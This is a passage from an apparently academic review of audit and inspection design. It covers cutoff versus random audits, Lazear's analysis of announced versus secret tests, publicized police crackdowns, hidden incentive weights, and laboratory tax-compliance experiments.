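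That method fails when thousands of inspectors each do a small part of the work, since none of them can noticeably change the total. They have no reason to make an effort unless they are paid for the evasion they find, but such pay draws them away from the best rule. Under a cutoff, all the hidden income belongs to people who report the cutoff or more, so inspectors paid by results will audit those people.

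Kotsogiannis and Serfes (2015), in *Optimal Performance Reward, Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, nevertheless base inspectors' optimal pay on the evasion they discover, because the office cannot observe how hard they work. Di Porto and colleagues show that paying inspectors for each cheat caught can work better than paying them in proportion to the tax recovered, and the Italian data are consistent with inspectors trying to catch as many cheats as possible.

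Limiting what the principal knows can also keep him willing to audit. In Pollrich's model, a supplier reports his cost to a mediator, who draws a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report. A low-cost supplier may therefore receive a contract that usually goes to high-cost suppliers, which gives the principal a reason to audit suppliers with that contract. If the supplier reported truthfully to the principal instead, the principal would already know the cost and have no reason to audit.

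Pollrich suggests that negotiated rulemaking, in which the parties work out a regulation's terms together, could serve as the mediator. But the mediator has to keep the report secret and select the contract at random with the right probabilities. Both sides must trust the mediator to do this, which moves the commitment problem from the principal to the mediator.

Published quotas are simpler. If the tax office in the example with two incomes must carry out 188 audits of low reports, it saves nothing by finding that taxpayers are honest. But a quota fixes only the number of audits, so the office can meet it with quick, superficial ones. If incomes vary more widely and the quota covers all reports, the office can also concentrate its audits where it expects the most revenue, which brings back the problem of inspectors paid by results.

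A public draw like the one described earlier removes the auditor's choice of whom to audit, and so does published software that picks the reports. But according to Caltech's article, the IRS's scoring formula does not commit it to anything because the formula is secret. Outsiders could not tell whether the IRS had followed the formula or changed it after the returns came in.

### Which rule outsiders can check

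An auditor can also keep a promise because breaking it would hurt him later. In the inspection game, an auditor who has promised a 20% audit rate saves 1 per case if he secretly stops auditing for a year while people still trust him. If they find out, his cost per case the next year is 5 instead of 1. Looking only one year ahead, he will keep his promise if the chance of discovery is at least 25%. Whether he keeps it therefore depends largely on how easily outsiders can spot a breach. As noted earlier, this gives cutoffs an advantage, which can be large.

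Suppose an office promises to audit every report below a cutoff but secretly skips one in ten. An observer who examines 16 of those reports has about an 81% chance of finding at least one that the office did not audit.

Under a lottery with a promised rate of 20%, the same neglect lowers the rate to 18%. The observer would need about 2,400 reports to have a similar chance of noticing. Even then, using that test, he would wrongly accuse one honest office in twenty.

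A public draw closes most of this gap because it makes each selected report like one below a cutoff. The observer again needs to examine only 16 of the selected reports.

Either rule needs someone with access to the files, such as an inspector general, to check whether the office followed it. Tax returns are confidential, and a taxpayer who knows that the office should have audited him has good reason to keep quiet.

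## Theory: whether to announce what will be tested

A principal who can make only a few checks has to decide whether to say in advance where he will make them. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, showed that when checks are rare and penalties are limited, announcing the checks deters more cheating than keeping them secret, even though people then know they can cheat safely on everything else.

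### Police on a road

Lazear's main example is a road of *Z* miles with *G* police, each of whom can watch one mile. (In the first section, *G* stood for the gain from cheating.) A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of *K* if the police catch him there.

If the city keeps the locations secret, each mile has a *G*/*Z* chance of a patrol, so speeding on it costs the driver *KG*/*Z* on average. Because every mile looks the same to him, he obeys the limit everywhere if that cost is more than *V* and speeds everywhere if it is less.

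If the city announces the locations, he knows he will pay *K* for speeding on a patrolled mile and nothing elsewhere. As long as *K* exceeds *V*, he obeys the limit on *G* miles and speeds on the rest. This is much like a cutoff rule, except that the city sets the boundary by location instead of by what people report.

Secrecy is therefore better when *V* is below *KG*/*Z*, and announcing is better when *V* is between *KG*/*Z* and *K*. If *V* is above *K*, neither policy deters anyone.

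Suppose a road has 100 miles and 5 police officers, each covering one mile. Speeding is worth 10 a mile to a driver, and the fine is 50. If the patrol locations are secret, the expected fine is only 2.5 a mile, so the driver speeds on all 100 miles. Announcing the locations stops him from speeding on the 5 patrolled miles. Secrecy would stop him on the whole road, but only if the fine were above 200.

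In general, secrecy works at a check rate of 5% only if the penalty is more than 20 times the gain, and at a rate of 1% only if it is more than 100 times the gain. When Lazear applies the model to taxes, *K* includes the tax that the cheat should have paid, so this condition is equivalent to the deterrence condition from the first section. Actual tax penalties are far too low to meet it at such rates.

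### Announcing a stretch instead of a spot

The city can also announce that it will patrol one stretch of the road but keep the exact locations secret. Lazear cites the California Highway Patrol, which announced on television that it would look for drunk drivers over the July 4 weekend of 2004 along 250 miles of Interstate 80, from San Francisco to the Nevada state line.

In the example, the city could announce that all five police will be somewhere on a particular 25-mile stretch. Each of those miles then has a 20% chance of a patrol and an average fine of 10, which is just enough to deter speeding. The driver obeys the limit on 25 miles instead of 5. The best length for the stretch is *KG*/*V* miles, or the whole road if the road is shorter than that. So a principal who can check 5% of items and impose a penalty of five times the gain can deter cheating on a quarter of them.

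The stretch also helps with a conflict that Lazear found between deterrence and revenue. For example, suppose a tax form has 100 items and the taxpayer owes 10 on each. The office can audit five items, and a cheat pays 50 for each false item the office finds.

| Items open to audit | Chance of an audit for each open item | Items reported honestly | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, audits secret | 5% | 0 | 250 |
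| 5, all announced | 100% | 5 | 50 |
| 25, audits secret among them | 20% | 25 | 250 |

In Lazear's comparison of the first two policies, secrecy deters no evasion but raises five times as much money, because the office collects penalties instead of plain tax. He likens this to setting a trap, but adds that taxpayers know the odds and the fines beforehand and choose to take the risk. He thinks the extra revenue matters for taxes because a government that gives it up has to raise the money another way. For speeding, he assumes that the harm on the road outweighs any lost fines.

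The third policy raises as much as secrecy and makes a quarter of the items honest. To be safe, the office would open 24 items, which makes honesty strictly better than cheating and brings in 240. The conflict therefore comes largely from comparing the two extremes. Deterring a cheat who is almost indifferent costs the office very little, as with the tax offices that audit for revenue.

### Easy and hard lessons

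Drivers and taxpayers in these examples all gain the same amount from every offence. Lazear's general version, presented as a problem about exams, allows the gain to vary. A student could learn any of *n* items, and the exam has *m* questions. Learning an item takes effort *V*. If he can't answer a question, he loses *K*, for example by becoming less likely to get into a good college. Each item he learns is worth *γ* to society.

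The teacher announces that a share *q* of the items may come up. Each of them then carries an expected penalty of

*X* = *Km* / (*qn*),

and the student learns it if *V* is less than *X*. He learns none of the other items unless they cost him nothing.

Let *S*(*X*) be the average damage per item when the expected penalty is *X*. It consists of the value lost on items that students don't learn and the effort they spend on items that they do. The total damage is

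*n* × [*q* × *S*(*X*) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(0)].

The best *q* depends on the shape of *S*. If *S* is concave, meaning that damage falls slowly at first and then faster as the penalty rises, the teacher should concentrate the penalty on as few items as possible and announce the questions. With a small penalty on every item, hardly anyone would learn anything. If *S* is convex, the first bit of penalty has the most effect, so the teacher should spread it over all the items and keep the questions secret. With other shapes, the teacher may do best to announce a list of possible questions that is longer than the exam.

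Lazear's example has 100 items and 10 questions, each item is worth 2, and *K* is 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.5 for an announced question and 0.05 for each item on a secret exam. Learning costs lie between 0 and 1, and the table adds a case where they are spread evenly over that range.

| Learning costs | Exam | Items learned | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | Announced | 2.5 | 195.8 |
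| Mostly high | Secret | 0.25 | 199.5 |
| Evenly spread | Announced | 5 | 191.3 |
| Evenly spread | Secret | 5 | 190.1 |
| Mostly low | Announced | 7.5 | 186.7 |
| Mostly low | Secret | 9.75 | 180.7 |

(Lazear's printed formula for *S* subtracts the average learning cost, which his graphs do not. The gap between the two exams is the same either way.)

When most items are hard to learn, announcing the questions leads students to learn ten times as many items as keeping them secret. When most items are easy, secrecy is better, because many are worth learning even for a 10% chance of being tested. When difficulty is spread evenly, students learn the same number of items either way, but they spend less effort if the questions are secret because they can pick the easiest items.

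None of these policies achieves much, because the penalty is too small. If students learned everything, the damage would be only 66.7 when costs are mostly high and 33.3 when they are mostly low. If *K* could rise from 0.5 to just over 10, the secret exam would make students learn every item in all three cases, while an announced exam could never get them to learn more than ten. The argument for announcing therefore depends on something keeping penalties low, as did the argument for auditing poor borrowers with certainty.

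When learning is easy, choosing a policy by exam scores would lead to the wrong choice. Students would answer 75% of the announced questions correctly and only about 10% of the secret ones, even though they would know more under the secret exam. Scores on announced questions also can't measure how much students know about the rest of the material, just as a cutoff rule can't measure cheating above the cutoff.

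In the later journal version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) states the general rule that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the desired action burdensome. He argues that teachers already follow it. A primary school teacher lists the ten words for Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may be told only the exam's subject. By the same reasoning, a teacher should announce the hardest topics and can leave the easy ones vague. If teachers themselves need checking, surprise checks suit those who enjoy teaching, since a small expected penalty is enough for them.

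A principal who can check almost everything has little reason to announce what he will check. Lazear finds that as testing becomes cheaper and the exam longer, the teacher should make more of the material eligible for questions.

### Items that differ and exams that repeat

Lazear treats all items as equally valuable, which makes announcing look worse than it often is. Suppose five of the 100 miles run past schools, and speeding does ten units of harm on each of those miles and one unit on each of the others. If the driver speeds everywhere, he does 145 units of harm. Five announced patrols outside the schools prevent 50 of those units, or about a third, while five announced patrols at random spots would prevent 5% on average. Lazear mentions that some items may matter more than others, with congested roads and basic literacy as his examples, but doesn't work out how this changes the comparison.

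Lazear also assumes that learning one item has no effect on the cost of learning another, which he admits is unrealistic. Calculus is easier for someone who knows algebra. A student who learned algebra for an announced exam might then learn calculus too, if there were even a small chance of a question on it. Under his scheme there is no such chance, because the teacher never tests anything off the list. Learning one item can also make another harder to learn, since a student can absorb only so much at one sitting.

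The model's largest omission is that when exams repeat, students can work out what will be tested from past exams. In the model, only the teacher decides how much they know about the questions. Lazear cites the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who noticed that a particular exam always had questions on regular polygons and never on irregular ones. Lazear also describes research by Koretz and colleagues, which found that scores fall when students switch to a new test and then recover over the years, but that students who take the old test again do worse on it than before.

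These students seem to have learned the test rather than the subject, although nobody had announced the questions. If an examiner draws his ten questions from the same 20 items on a list of 100 every year, students will eventually ignore the other 80. The 20 items then work like an announced list, except that he never chose them for that purpose, and they may leave out the most valuable items. Lazear points out that higher stakes make this worse, because people have more reason to find out what will be tested. The questions stay secret only if the examiner makes a fresh draw from the whole list each time.

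### Publicized crackdowns

A principal can concentrate checks on certain people instead of certain items. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, imagine 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain that the police would catch them. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two kinds apart.

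If the police choose 50 people at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. Suppose the police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes. If half of the potential criminals and half of everyone else have brown eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend. Eye colour is unrelated to crime, but using it lets the police concentrate their checks on half the population, where the threat is then strong enough to deter crime.

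Citizens must know about the crackdown beforehand and be unable to change groups. If the groups were based on eye color, a criminal could escape by wearing blue contact lenses, just as the dentist could escape an audit by calling himself a waiter.

In the general model, a person gains *x* from an offence, the police check him with probability *p*, and the penalty is *T*. He offends if *x* is greater than *pT*. If each increase in *p* prevents fewer offences than the one before, the police should check everyone at the same rate. Otherwise, a crackdown, in which they check one group more often than another, may be better. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police almost never need more than two groups.

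They also criticize Lazear's scheme because it never checks the group outside the crackdown. Suppose half of 100 drivers stop speeding at a 10% chance of a check, the other half stop only at 90%, and the police can make 50 checks. If the police give every driver a 50% chance of a check, 50 speed. If they check about 56 drivers at 90% and ignore the rest, about 44 speed. But if they check 50 drivers at 90% and the other 50 at 10%, only 25 speed, because the 10% chance deters half of the second group.

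Eeckhout and colleagues compared the theory with police records from the Belgian province of East Flanders for 2000 to mid-2003, which cover about 6.5 million vehicles. The police announced radar checks on a particular section of highway during a six-hour period. They didn't reveal the direction, the exact place or the exact hours, and they hid the machine. They also made some unannounced checks.

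On the A14 highway, an announcement raised a driver's chance of passing a radar machine from 1.7% to 24.4%. After allowing for traffic, season and time of day, Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that the announcement cut the share of vehicles speeding from 5.0% to about 4.5%. On the A10, the chance of passing a machine rose from 0.8% to 20.1%, and the share speeding fell from about 3% to between 2.6% and 2.9%.

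So announcements deterred speeding, but roughly nine in ten of the drivers who would have sped still did. Some may not have heard the announcement, and others may not have been worried by a chance of about one in four. Lazear's simple model, in which announced checks are certain and everyone knows about them, predicts a much larger effect.

Criminologists have also explained crackdowns by arguing that a show of force makes people overestimate the risk of being caught at other times. The Belgian data don't support this, because speeding on the other roads did not fall when the police announced a check on one road.

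The data fit the theory's prediction about budgets fairly well. The Belgian police could issue only a limited number of tickets each year, and the number on these highways rose from about 34,000 in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002. The police used the increase mostly to announce checks more often, as the theory recommends. The share of periods and road sections with an announcement rose from 1.2% to 6.2%, and the chance of a check during an announcement stayed about the same. But on days without an announcement, the average chance of a check on the A14 rose from 1.1% to 2.4%, while the theory predicts that it should have stayed constant.

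Crackdowns are more attractive when the police can issue only a limited number of tickets than when they can make only a limited number of checks. In a crackdown, the police check most where fewer people are offending, so they can make more checks for each ticket they issue. Eeckhout and colleagues show that crackdowns can be best for a force limited by tickets even where a force limited by officers should check everyone equally.

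They could not test directly whether crackdowns worked better than equal checks would have. That would require knowing how drivers respond to intermediate rates, such as 10%, which the police hardly ever used.

Their estimate of the value of more tickets is also uncertain. They calculate that 10,000 more tickets would stop about 4,000 drivers from speeding, at a cost of about $6.8 million for each life saved, which they consider close to efficient. Their estimates of how many drivers would stop range from 763 to 10,291, depending on the road and the statistical method. With the lowest figure, the cost is about $32 million for each life saved.

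Sweden provides another example. Radiotjänst, the company that collected the country's television fee, publicized special checks in three to five areas every year.

### Hiding what counts

In Lazear's model, secrecy is useful only because the principal can't check everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, found that a principal who measures all of an agent's work can still benefit from keeping secret how much each part will count.

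Ederer and colleagues trace the argument for not announcing what will be tested to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would prepare every subject if they couldn't predict the exam. Their modern examples include *U.S. News*, which publishes the weights behind its ranking of American law schools. Some schools have responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raises their median test scores, and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

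In the model, an agent does two tasks and finds one of them easier, but the principal doesn't know which. The principal wants both done. Pay is linear in measured output, with a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit.

If the principal publishes equal rates for both tasks, the agent works only on the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would help if the principal knew which it was. He could offer two contracts and let the agent choose, but the agent would pick the one that pays more for the task he finds easier and work only on that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

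The principal can instead toss a coin after the work is done and pay 100 a unit for one task and nothing for the other. Suppose the harder task takes 20% more effort per unit, and the agent has enough energy for 10 units of the easier one. If he does only the easier task, he has an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. With the same effort, he could do about 4.5 units of each and be sure of about 455. A risk-neutral agent would do only the easier task, because its average pay of 500 is higher than 455, but a sufficiently cautious one would divide his effort.

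More generally, the principal pays *β* a unit for the task that the coin favours and *kβ* for the other, where *k* lies between −1 and 1. If *λ* is the cost of the harder task relative to the easier one and *r* measures the agent's dislike of risk, an agent who works on both tasks does more of the easier one by

ln[(*λ* − *k*) / (1 − *kλ*)] / [*rβ*(1 − *k*)].

With *λ* = 1.2, *k* = 0 and *β* = 1, the harder task makes up 45% of the agent's output if *r* is 4 and 29% if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.4 or less, he ignores the harder task. A lower *k* makes the coin toss riskier and his effort more balanced.

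The agent wants compensation for the risk, so hidden weights are not always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues show that a published contract is better if any of the following holds:

- The principal knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent finds both tasks equally hard, and the errors in measuring them are not perfectly correlated.
- The agent doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks.
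- The principal's wish for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for one task.

Hidden weights are better if the principal cares enough about balance and either the agent only slightly prefers one task, or the agent is very averse to risk and the principal measures output accurately. They are also better if the measurement errors are very small or almost perfectly correlated, because the principal then loses little by rewarding the tasks so unequally. In the limit, he does as well in each of these three cases as if he knew which task the agent found easier.

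Ederer and colleagues' case for secrecy depends on keeping pay linear. A principal who could use any formula, however complicated, could publish one that rewarded balance directly and spared the agent the gamble. They defend linear pay by arguing that agents understand it, and cite experiments in which people made worse choices when pay schemes were complex.

Unlike the audit lotteries, hidden weights do not require the principal to keep a promise about the odds. The agent behaves the same way if the principal secretly picks the weights while the agent is working. If the principal picks them after seeing the results, the agent divides his effort even more evenly, because he expects the principal to choose whichever weights cost less. If he did only the easier task, that task would probably count for little.

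## Laboratory experiments on audit selection rules

Laboratory experiments can compare random selection with a fixed cutoff on similar people, which no tax agency is likely to do. In most of them, auditing low reports works better than auditing at random, but people respond to the odds of an audit much less sharply than they do in the models.

### The standard design

Alm, Jackson and McKee, in *The Effects of Communication Among Taxpayers on Compliance*, describe a typical experiment. Students sit at computers in groups of eight and earn 60 to 100 lab dollars a round by clicking the digits 1 to 9 in order, with the fastest earning the most. A screen that looks like a tax form shows them the tax rate, the penalty and the chance of an audit, and they enter the income they want to report. The computer then draws numbered balls to choose whom to audit. After 30 rounds, the students exchange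 their lab dollars for cash, receiving $19 to $37 for an hour and a half.

The tax rate was 35%, and the audit rate varied between 5% and 40%. A student caught by an audit paid 150% of the tax he had evaded. In the paper's formula, the 150% includes the tax itself, so cheating makes money on average at any audit rate below two thirds. Students who cared only about average earnings would therefore have reported no income. However, the share of income students reported, known as the compliance rate, mostly rose with the audit rate.

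Other experiments show the same gradual response. *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*, by Fonseca and Myles, describes one with 187 people, mostly students, in South Africa and Botswana. One set of treatments had a fine rate of 3. At that rate, people should in theory switch from reporting nothing to reporting everything at an audit rate of 25%, or 33% if the fine already includes the tax. In South Africa, compliance rose from 51% at an audit rate of 10% to 70% at a rate of 40%, and in Botswana it rose from 56% to 75%.

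### Cutoffs against random audits

In 1991, Collins and Plumlee compared three ways of choosing whom to audit while holding the expected number of audits constant. According to Fonseca and Myles, the 120 business and economics students in the experiment earned about $10 each by decoding letters. The tax rate was 30% or 60%, and the fine was 1.2 or 2 times the unpaid tax. Some students had a 20% chance of a random audit. Others faced a cutoff set so that the lowest 20% of reports would fall below it. For the rest, the experimenters used a practice round to estimate what each student could earn, then chose whom to audit based on both that estimate and the student's report.

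Students hid less income under the scheme with estimates than under random audits. Kamijo, Masuda and Uemura (2015) found in *Who is audited?* that auditing the lowest reports also improved compliance. Both schemes used the same number of audits as the random one, so compliance improved because the audits were better chosen.

Alm, Cronshaw and McKee tested more rules in 1993 but let the number of audits differ between rules. Their students, in groups of ten, received random incomes between 2 and 4 units, paid tax at 30%, and faced a fine of twice the unpaid tax. Under the cutoff rule, the experimenters audited every report below 2.5 units and 5% of the others. Two further rules audited 5% of reports at random. If this caught a student cheating, one rule also audited his next two reports, and the other audited his last two. The table gives the results reported by Fonseca and Myles.

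| Rule | Compliance | Audits per round | Tax per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5% | 28% | 0.31 | 2.48 |
| Random, 30% | 34% | 3.31 | 3.05 |
| Random, 50% | 49% | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Cutoff at 2.5 | 81% | 3.94 | 7.32 |
| Cheats' next two reports | 52% | 1.44 | 4.67 |
| Cheats' last two reports | 56% | 0.75 | 5.08 |

The cutoff produced far more compliance than the 50% lottery with slightly fewer audits. Linear interpolation between the two higher random audit rates suggests that a lottery with 3.94 audits per round would have achieved about 44% compliance, so the cutoff nearly doubled compliance for the same number of audits.

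The cutoff result is also close to what theory predicts. If everyone with less than 2.5 had reported honestly and everyone else had reported 2.5, the group would have paid 7.25 in tax per round, almost exactly what it actually paid. But there would have been only about 3.1 audits per round, and there were 3.94. Some students with higher incomes probably reported less than 2.5 even though an audit was certain, while others reported more than they needed to.

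A tax office with expensive audits might prefer a rule of checking the past records of people it catches. The cutoff brought in 2.24 more tax per round than that rule but needed 3.19 more audits. Ignoring fines, the cutoff is better only if an audit costs less than 0.70, compared with an average tax bill of 0.90.

Theory does not explain why looking back worked so well. When the experimenters checked the last two reports of everyone they audited, honest or not, compliance was only 29%. Cheating in every round carried the same risk under both versions and, at a 5% audit rate, was profitable under both. The students may have misjudged the odds, or the groups may have differed.

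### A cutoff with just enough audits

In theory, a cutoff rule can deter cheating on proportional taxes without auditing every report below the cutoff. Kamijo and colleagues tested a cutoff with the lowest audit probability that should deter cheating. Each student in a group of four received a private income between 0 and 1,000 yen and owed 20% of it in tax. Audited students paid 60% of any income they had hidden, so the lowest probability that should deter cheating was one third. The computer audited reports below 750 yen with that probability and never audited higher ones.

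They compared this cutoff with two rules that audited one person in each group, either at random or whoever reported the least. In two more treatments, a student playing the auditor saw the reports and then chose freely whom to audit. In one treatment the auditor had to choose exactly one person, and in the other the auditor could pay 600 yen for each additional audit. The table shows the results in yen per taxpayer per round. If everyone had been honest, the average tax would have been about 100 yen.

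| Rule | Predicted tax on reports | Actual tax on reports | Collected in audits | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 52.3 | 40.2 | 92.5 |
| Cutoff at 750 | 93.6 | 61.4 | 32.7 | 94.1 |
| Lowest report | 68.2 | 62.6 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| Auditor's choice, one audit | 0 | 56.0 | 34.1 | 90.1 |
| Auditor's choice, extra audits allowed | 0 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 98.1 |

The cutoff was predicted to collect almost all the tax without penalties, but students reported only 59% of their income under it. At an audit probability of exactly one third, students with less than 750 had no financial reason to prefer honest reporting. Total revenue still came within a yen of the prediction, because penalties made up for the missing tax.

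In a later version of the paper, Kamijo, Masuda and Uemura (2017) added a cutoff at 500 with an audit probability of one half. Falsely reporting an income below 500 lost money on average. Among students with incomes up to 500, 52% reported the exact truth, compared with 37% under the first cutoff. Average compliance was 64%, even though people with incomes above 500 had less reason to report their full income.

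That is still far below full honesty among the people the rule was supposed to deter. Together with the 1993 experiment, it suggests that a principal who audits with the lowest probability that should deter dishonesty will get less honesty than expected, and so needs to audit more often.

The new cutoff may have led to many more audits than the other rules. Kamijo and colleagues chose the numbers so that every rule would lead to one audit per group if people behaved as predicted. But if everybody reported less than the cutoff, the first cutoff would lead to 1.33 audits per group and the second to two. The random and lowest-report rules always led to one.

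Auditing the lowest report gave the highest compliance, at 66%. In theory, this rule works much like the cutoff. If the other three people are honest, a report of *r* is the lowest with probability (1 − *r*/1,000)³, which falls to one third at about 306. People who earn less than that should tell the truth, and people who earn more should hide more as their income rises.

Low earners responded most to the lowest-report rule. In the bottom third of incomes, compliance was 79% under that rule, 55% under the cutoff at 750 and 50% under random audits. In the top third, compliance was highest under the cutoff, at 66%, compared with 57% under the lowest-report rule and 50% under random audits. Kamijo and colleagues point out that an office needs to know how incomes are distributed to find the best cutoff, but not to audit the lowest report.

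The ranking of these rules is less certain than it looks from the averages. When Kamijo and colleagues treated each student's average compliance as one observation, only the difference between the lowest-report and random rules was statistically significant. But in a regression in the 2017 version, which adjusts for students' attitudes to tax and risk among other things, compliance was 8.5 percentage points higher under the lowest-report rule than under the cutoff at 750.

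Human auditors who could buy extra audits collected the most money, although they audited more than one person in only 7 of 160 cases. This was surprising because they could not commit to a rule, and in the equilibrium that Kamijo and colleagues describe, everyone reports nothing and the auditor picks at random. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people who can't work out an auditor's strategy overestimate their risk. The auditors' advantage is uncertain, because only the difference from the lowest-report rule came close to statistical significance.

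### When taxpayers can agree on a low report

A rule that compares reports with one another gives taxpayers a reason to cooperate against it. Suppose five people each earn 100, and the office audits whoever reports furthest below the group's average. If all five report 100, someone who switches to 50 lowers the average to 90 and is certain to be audited, so honest reporting is stable. But if all five report zero, nobody is below the average and the office audits no one. Any amount between zero and 100 is stable in the same way if all five report it, and the taxpayers all prefer zero.

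In 2004, Alm and McKee ran an audit experiment with groups of five students who knew that they all had the same income. According to Fonseca and Myles, average compliance was 55% when the students could not communicate. When they could discuss their reports in an online chat, it fell to 1.7%.

Random audits helped restore some honesty. When the experimenters added them for rounds in which nobody was far enough below the average to be audited, compliance was 24% with chat and 71% without it. Random selection removes the certainty of escaping an audit, which is what makes an agreement attractive.

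In some treatments without chat, the experimenters tolerated reports up to a certain distance below the average. Compliance rose from 55% with no tolerance to 63% with a tolerance of 0.25 and 75% with a tolerance of 0.5. The tolerance should have encouraged people to report a little less than the others, and there is no good explanation for why compliance rose instead.

Communication between taxpayers can increase compliance. In the experiment with random audits described by Alm and colleagues, students could send one another ready-made messages, such as that they had been audited and had reported all their taxes, whether or not this was true. The messages reduced compliance at the lowest audit rate but increased it at intermediate rates and overall. Students facing random audits could not reduce their chance of being audited by agreeing on what to report, so they had less to gain from colluding.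 An official announcement of how many audits had taken place reduced compliance.

Kamijo and colleagues made collusion almost impossible by giving students different private incomes, preventing them from communicating, and changing their partners every round. The lowest-report rule performed well under these conditions, but it may not perform as well in a small trade whose members know one another.

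### Audit tournaments

Regulators of pollution or workplace safety can also make firms compete to avoid an audit. *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability* (Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014) reports that Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee compared random audits with two such competitive schemes in 2011, and that firms reported more under the competitive schemes.

Cason and colleagues ran their own comparison with 120 students at Purdue University, using the same number of audits under each rule. The students played firms in fixed groups of five for 25 rounds. Each firm chose an output of up to 40 units, which benefited that firm but harmed the group. It then reported an output and paid 0.70 for each unit reported. The computer audited two firms in every group.

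In the random treatment, it drew the two firms by lottery. In the tournament, it estimated each firm's output with a random error of up to 17 units either way, then inspected the two firms with the largest gaps between estimated and reported output.

A firm saves 0.70 for each unit it hides. Under the lottery, each additional hidden unit raises the fine but not the chance of an inspection, and theory predicts that firms will hide 21 units. In the tournament, each additional hidden unit also raises the chance of an inspection by about three percentage points, so theory predicts that firms will hide only 8.9.

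On average, firms hid about 15 units under the lottery and about 4 in the tournament. Under the lottery they learned to hide more, and by the last five rounds they hid close to the predicted amount. In the tournament they hid only about half the predicted amount throughout. Cason and colleagues compare this to the way people bid too much in a contest because they want to win.

Firms underreported by smaller amounts in the tournament, but almost as often. In every treatment, between 70% and 90% of reports were too low. Firms also produced less in the tournament, which theory did not predict, and this raised the groups' joint benefit from 61% to 77% of the maximum. Showing everyone's photographs and the inspected firms' true output made no significant difference.

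Inspections in the tournament uncovered 5.7 hidden units each, compared with 15.0 under the lottery. Judging inspections by how much they uncovered would have made the tournament's look worse, even though they were better. The same problem arises with a cutoff that deters cheating.

Besides competition, the tournament had the advantage of using an estimate of each firm's output, which the lottery ignored. An agency without such estimates could not copy it exactly. The lowest-report rule in the Japanese experiment used only the reports and raised compliance by a more modest 15 percentage points over random audits. A fairer test of competition would give the tournament and the lottery the same information.

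In a later experiment, Goeschl, Oestreich and Soldà (*Compliance and Truthfulness*, 2023) compared random and competitive audits of emissions, with and without giving participants information about others' emissions. They measured both whether emissions met a regulatory target and whether reports were true. The information helped only under competitive audits, as their theory predicted.

### Audits based on past records

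Several schemes, including Greenberg's, try to save inspections by moving people between audit groups according to their record. Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, tested two of them against random audits. One, proposed by Winston Harrington, targets people according to their past compliance. The other, designed by Friesen, was meant to be optimal.

Clark and colleagues found a trade-off between increasing compliance and reducing inspections, so it is hard to call any scheme best without knowing what an inspection costs and how much harm a violation does. The same problem arose in choosing between the cutoff and the look-back rule in the 1993 experiment.

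*Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance* (Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu, 2015) combines the use of past records with a tournament in which firms compete on compliance to avoid being targeted for future audits. The design allows firms to differ in how much they pollute, while earlier models of targeting usually excluded such differences because they represented only a single typical firm.

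People respond to past-record schemes less sharply than they should. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) explain this with a model in which people choose more profitable strategies more often, but not always. Someone who would gain a lot by complying nearly always complies, while someone who would gain a little complies only a little more than half the time.

Noisy choices could also explain a puzzle in the Japanese results. Compliance under random audits was 51% when theory predicted zero, but under the cutoff at 750 it was far below the prediction. Kamijo and colleagues note that a fixed share of unconditionally honest students would explain the first result but make the second harder to understand. Noise would push compliance towards the middle under both rules.

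The stakes were small enough for noise to matter. Under random audits, hiding an income of 500 yen earned a student 25 yen on average, or about 22 US cents. Since the experimenters paid for only three of the 20 rounds, the expected gain was about three cents.

### The effect of being audited

Beer and colleagues point out that, in the standard model, a taxpayer learns nothing new from an audit because he already knows the odds of being audited. In several experiments, however, people complied less after an audit.

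In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, students under random inspections were more likely to hide everything if the computer had inspected them in the previous round. They seem to have thought that one inspection made another less likely, although the draws were independent. Alm and McKee also found lower compliance after an audit. Kamijo and colleagues found lower compliance after a penalty, but their result is harder to interpret because only cheats pay penalties, and a student who cheated once may have been inclined to cheat again anyway.

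Outside the laboratory, people don't know the true odds of being audited, and an audit may convince them that the risk is higher than they thought. The experiments with announced probabilities cannot measure that effect.

### What students and announced odds leave open

Telling people the audit rate can change which audit policy looks best. In a 1982 experiment with 54 Colorado students, Spicer and Thomas varied the rate between 5% and 25%. According to Fonseca and Myles, a higher rate reduced the share of tax evaded only among students who knew the exact figures.

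Uncertainty about the chance of an audit can itself deter tax evasion. In a 1992 experiment, Alm, Jackson and McKee told some students that the audit probability was 4% and others that it was equally likely to be 2% or 6%. Compliance was 26% when the probability was known and 48% when it was uncertain. But when the experimenters doubled the tax revenue and shared it among the group, uncertainty slightly lowered compliance, from 56% to 52%.

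Results can also vary a lot without any change in the audit rule. The same researchers ran a similar experiment that year with the same tax rate, fine and audit probability. Without shared revenue, compliance was 33%, compared with 26% in the experiment above. With shared revenue, it was 37%, compared with 56%. A ten-point difference between rules tested on a few dozen students therefore needs to be replicated before an agency relies on it.

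In *Deterrence Effect of Auditing Rules*, Tan and Yim (2010) tested Yim's bounded rule, under which a taxpayer's chance of being audited depends on how many others file low reports. Kamijo and colleagues cite later work by Tan and Yim as evidence that people overestimate the chance of an audit when it is ambiguous. If so, a small fixed audit budget might deter more cheating than the theory predicts, at least until people learn the true odds.

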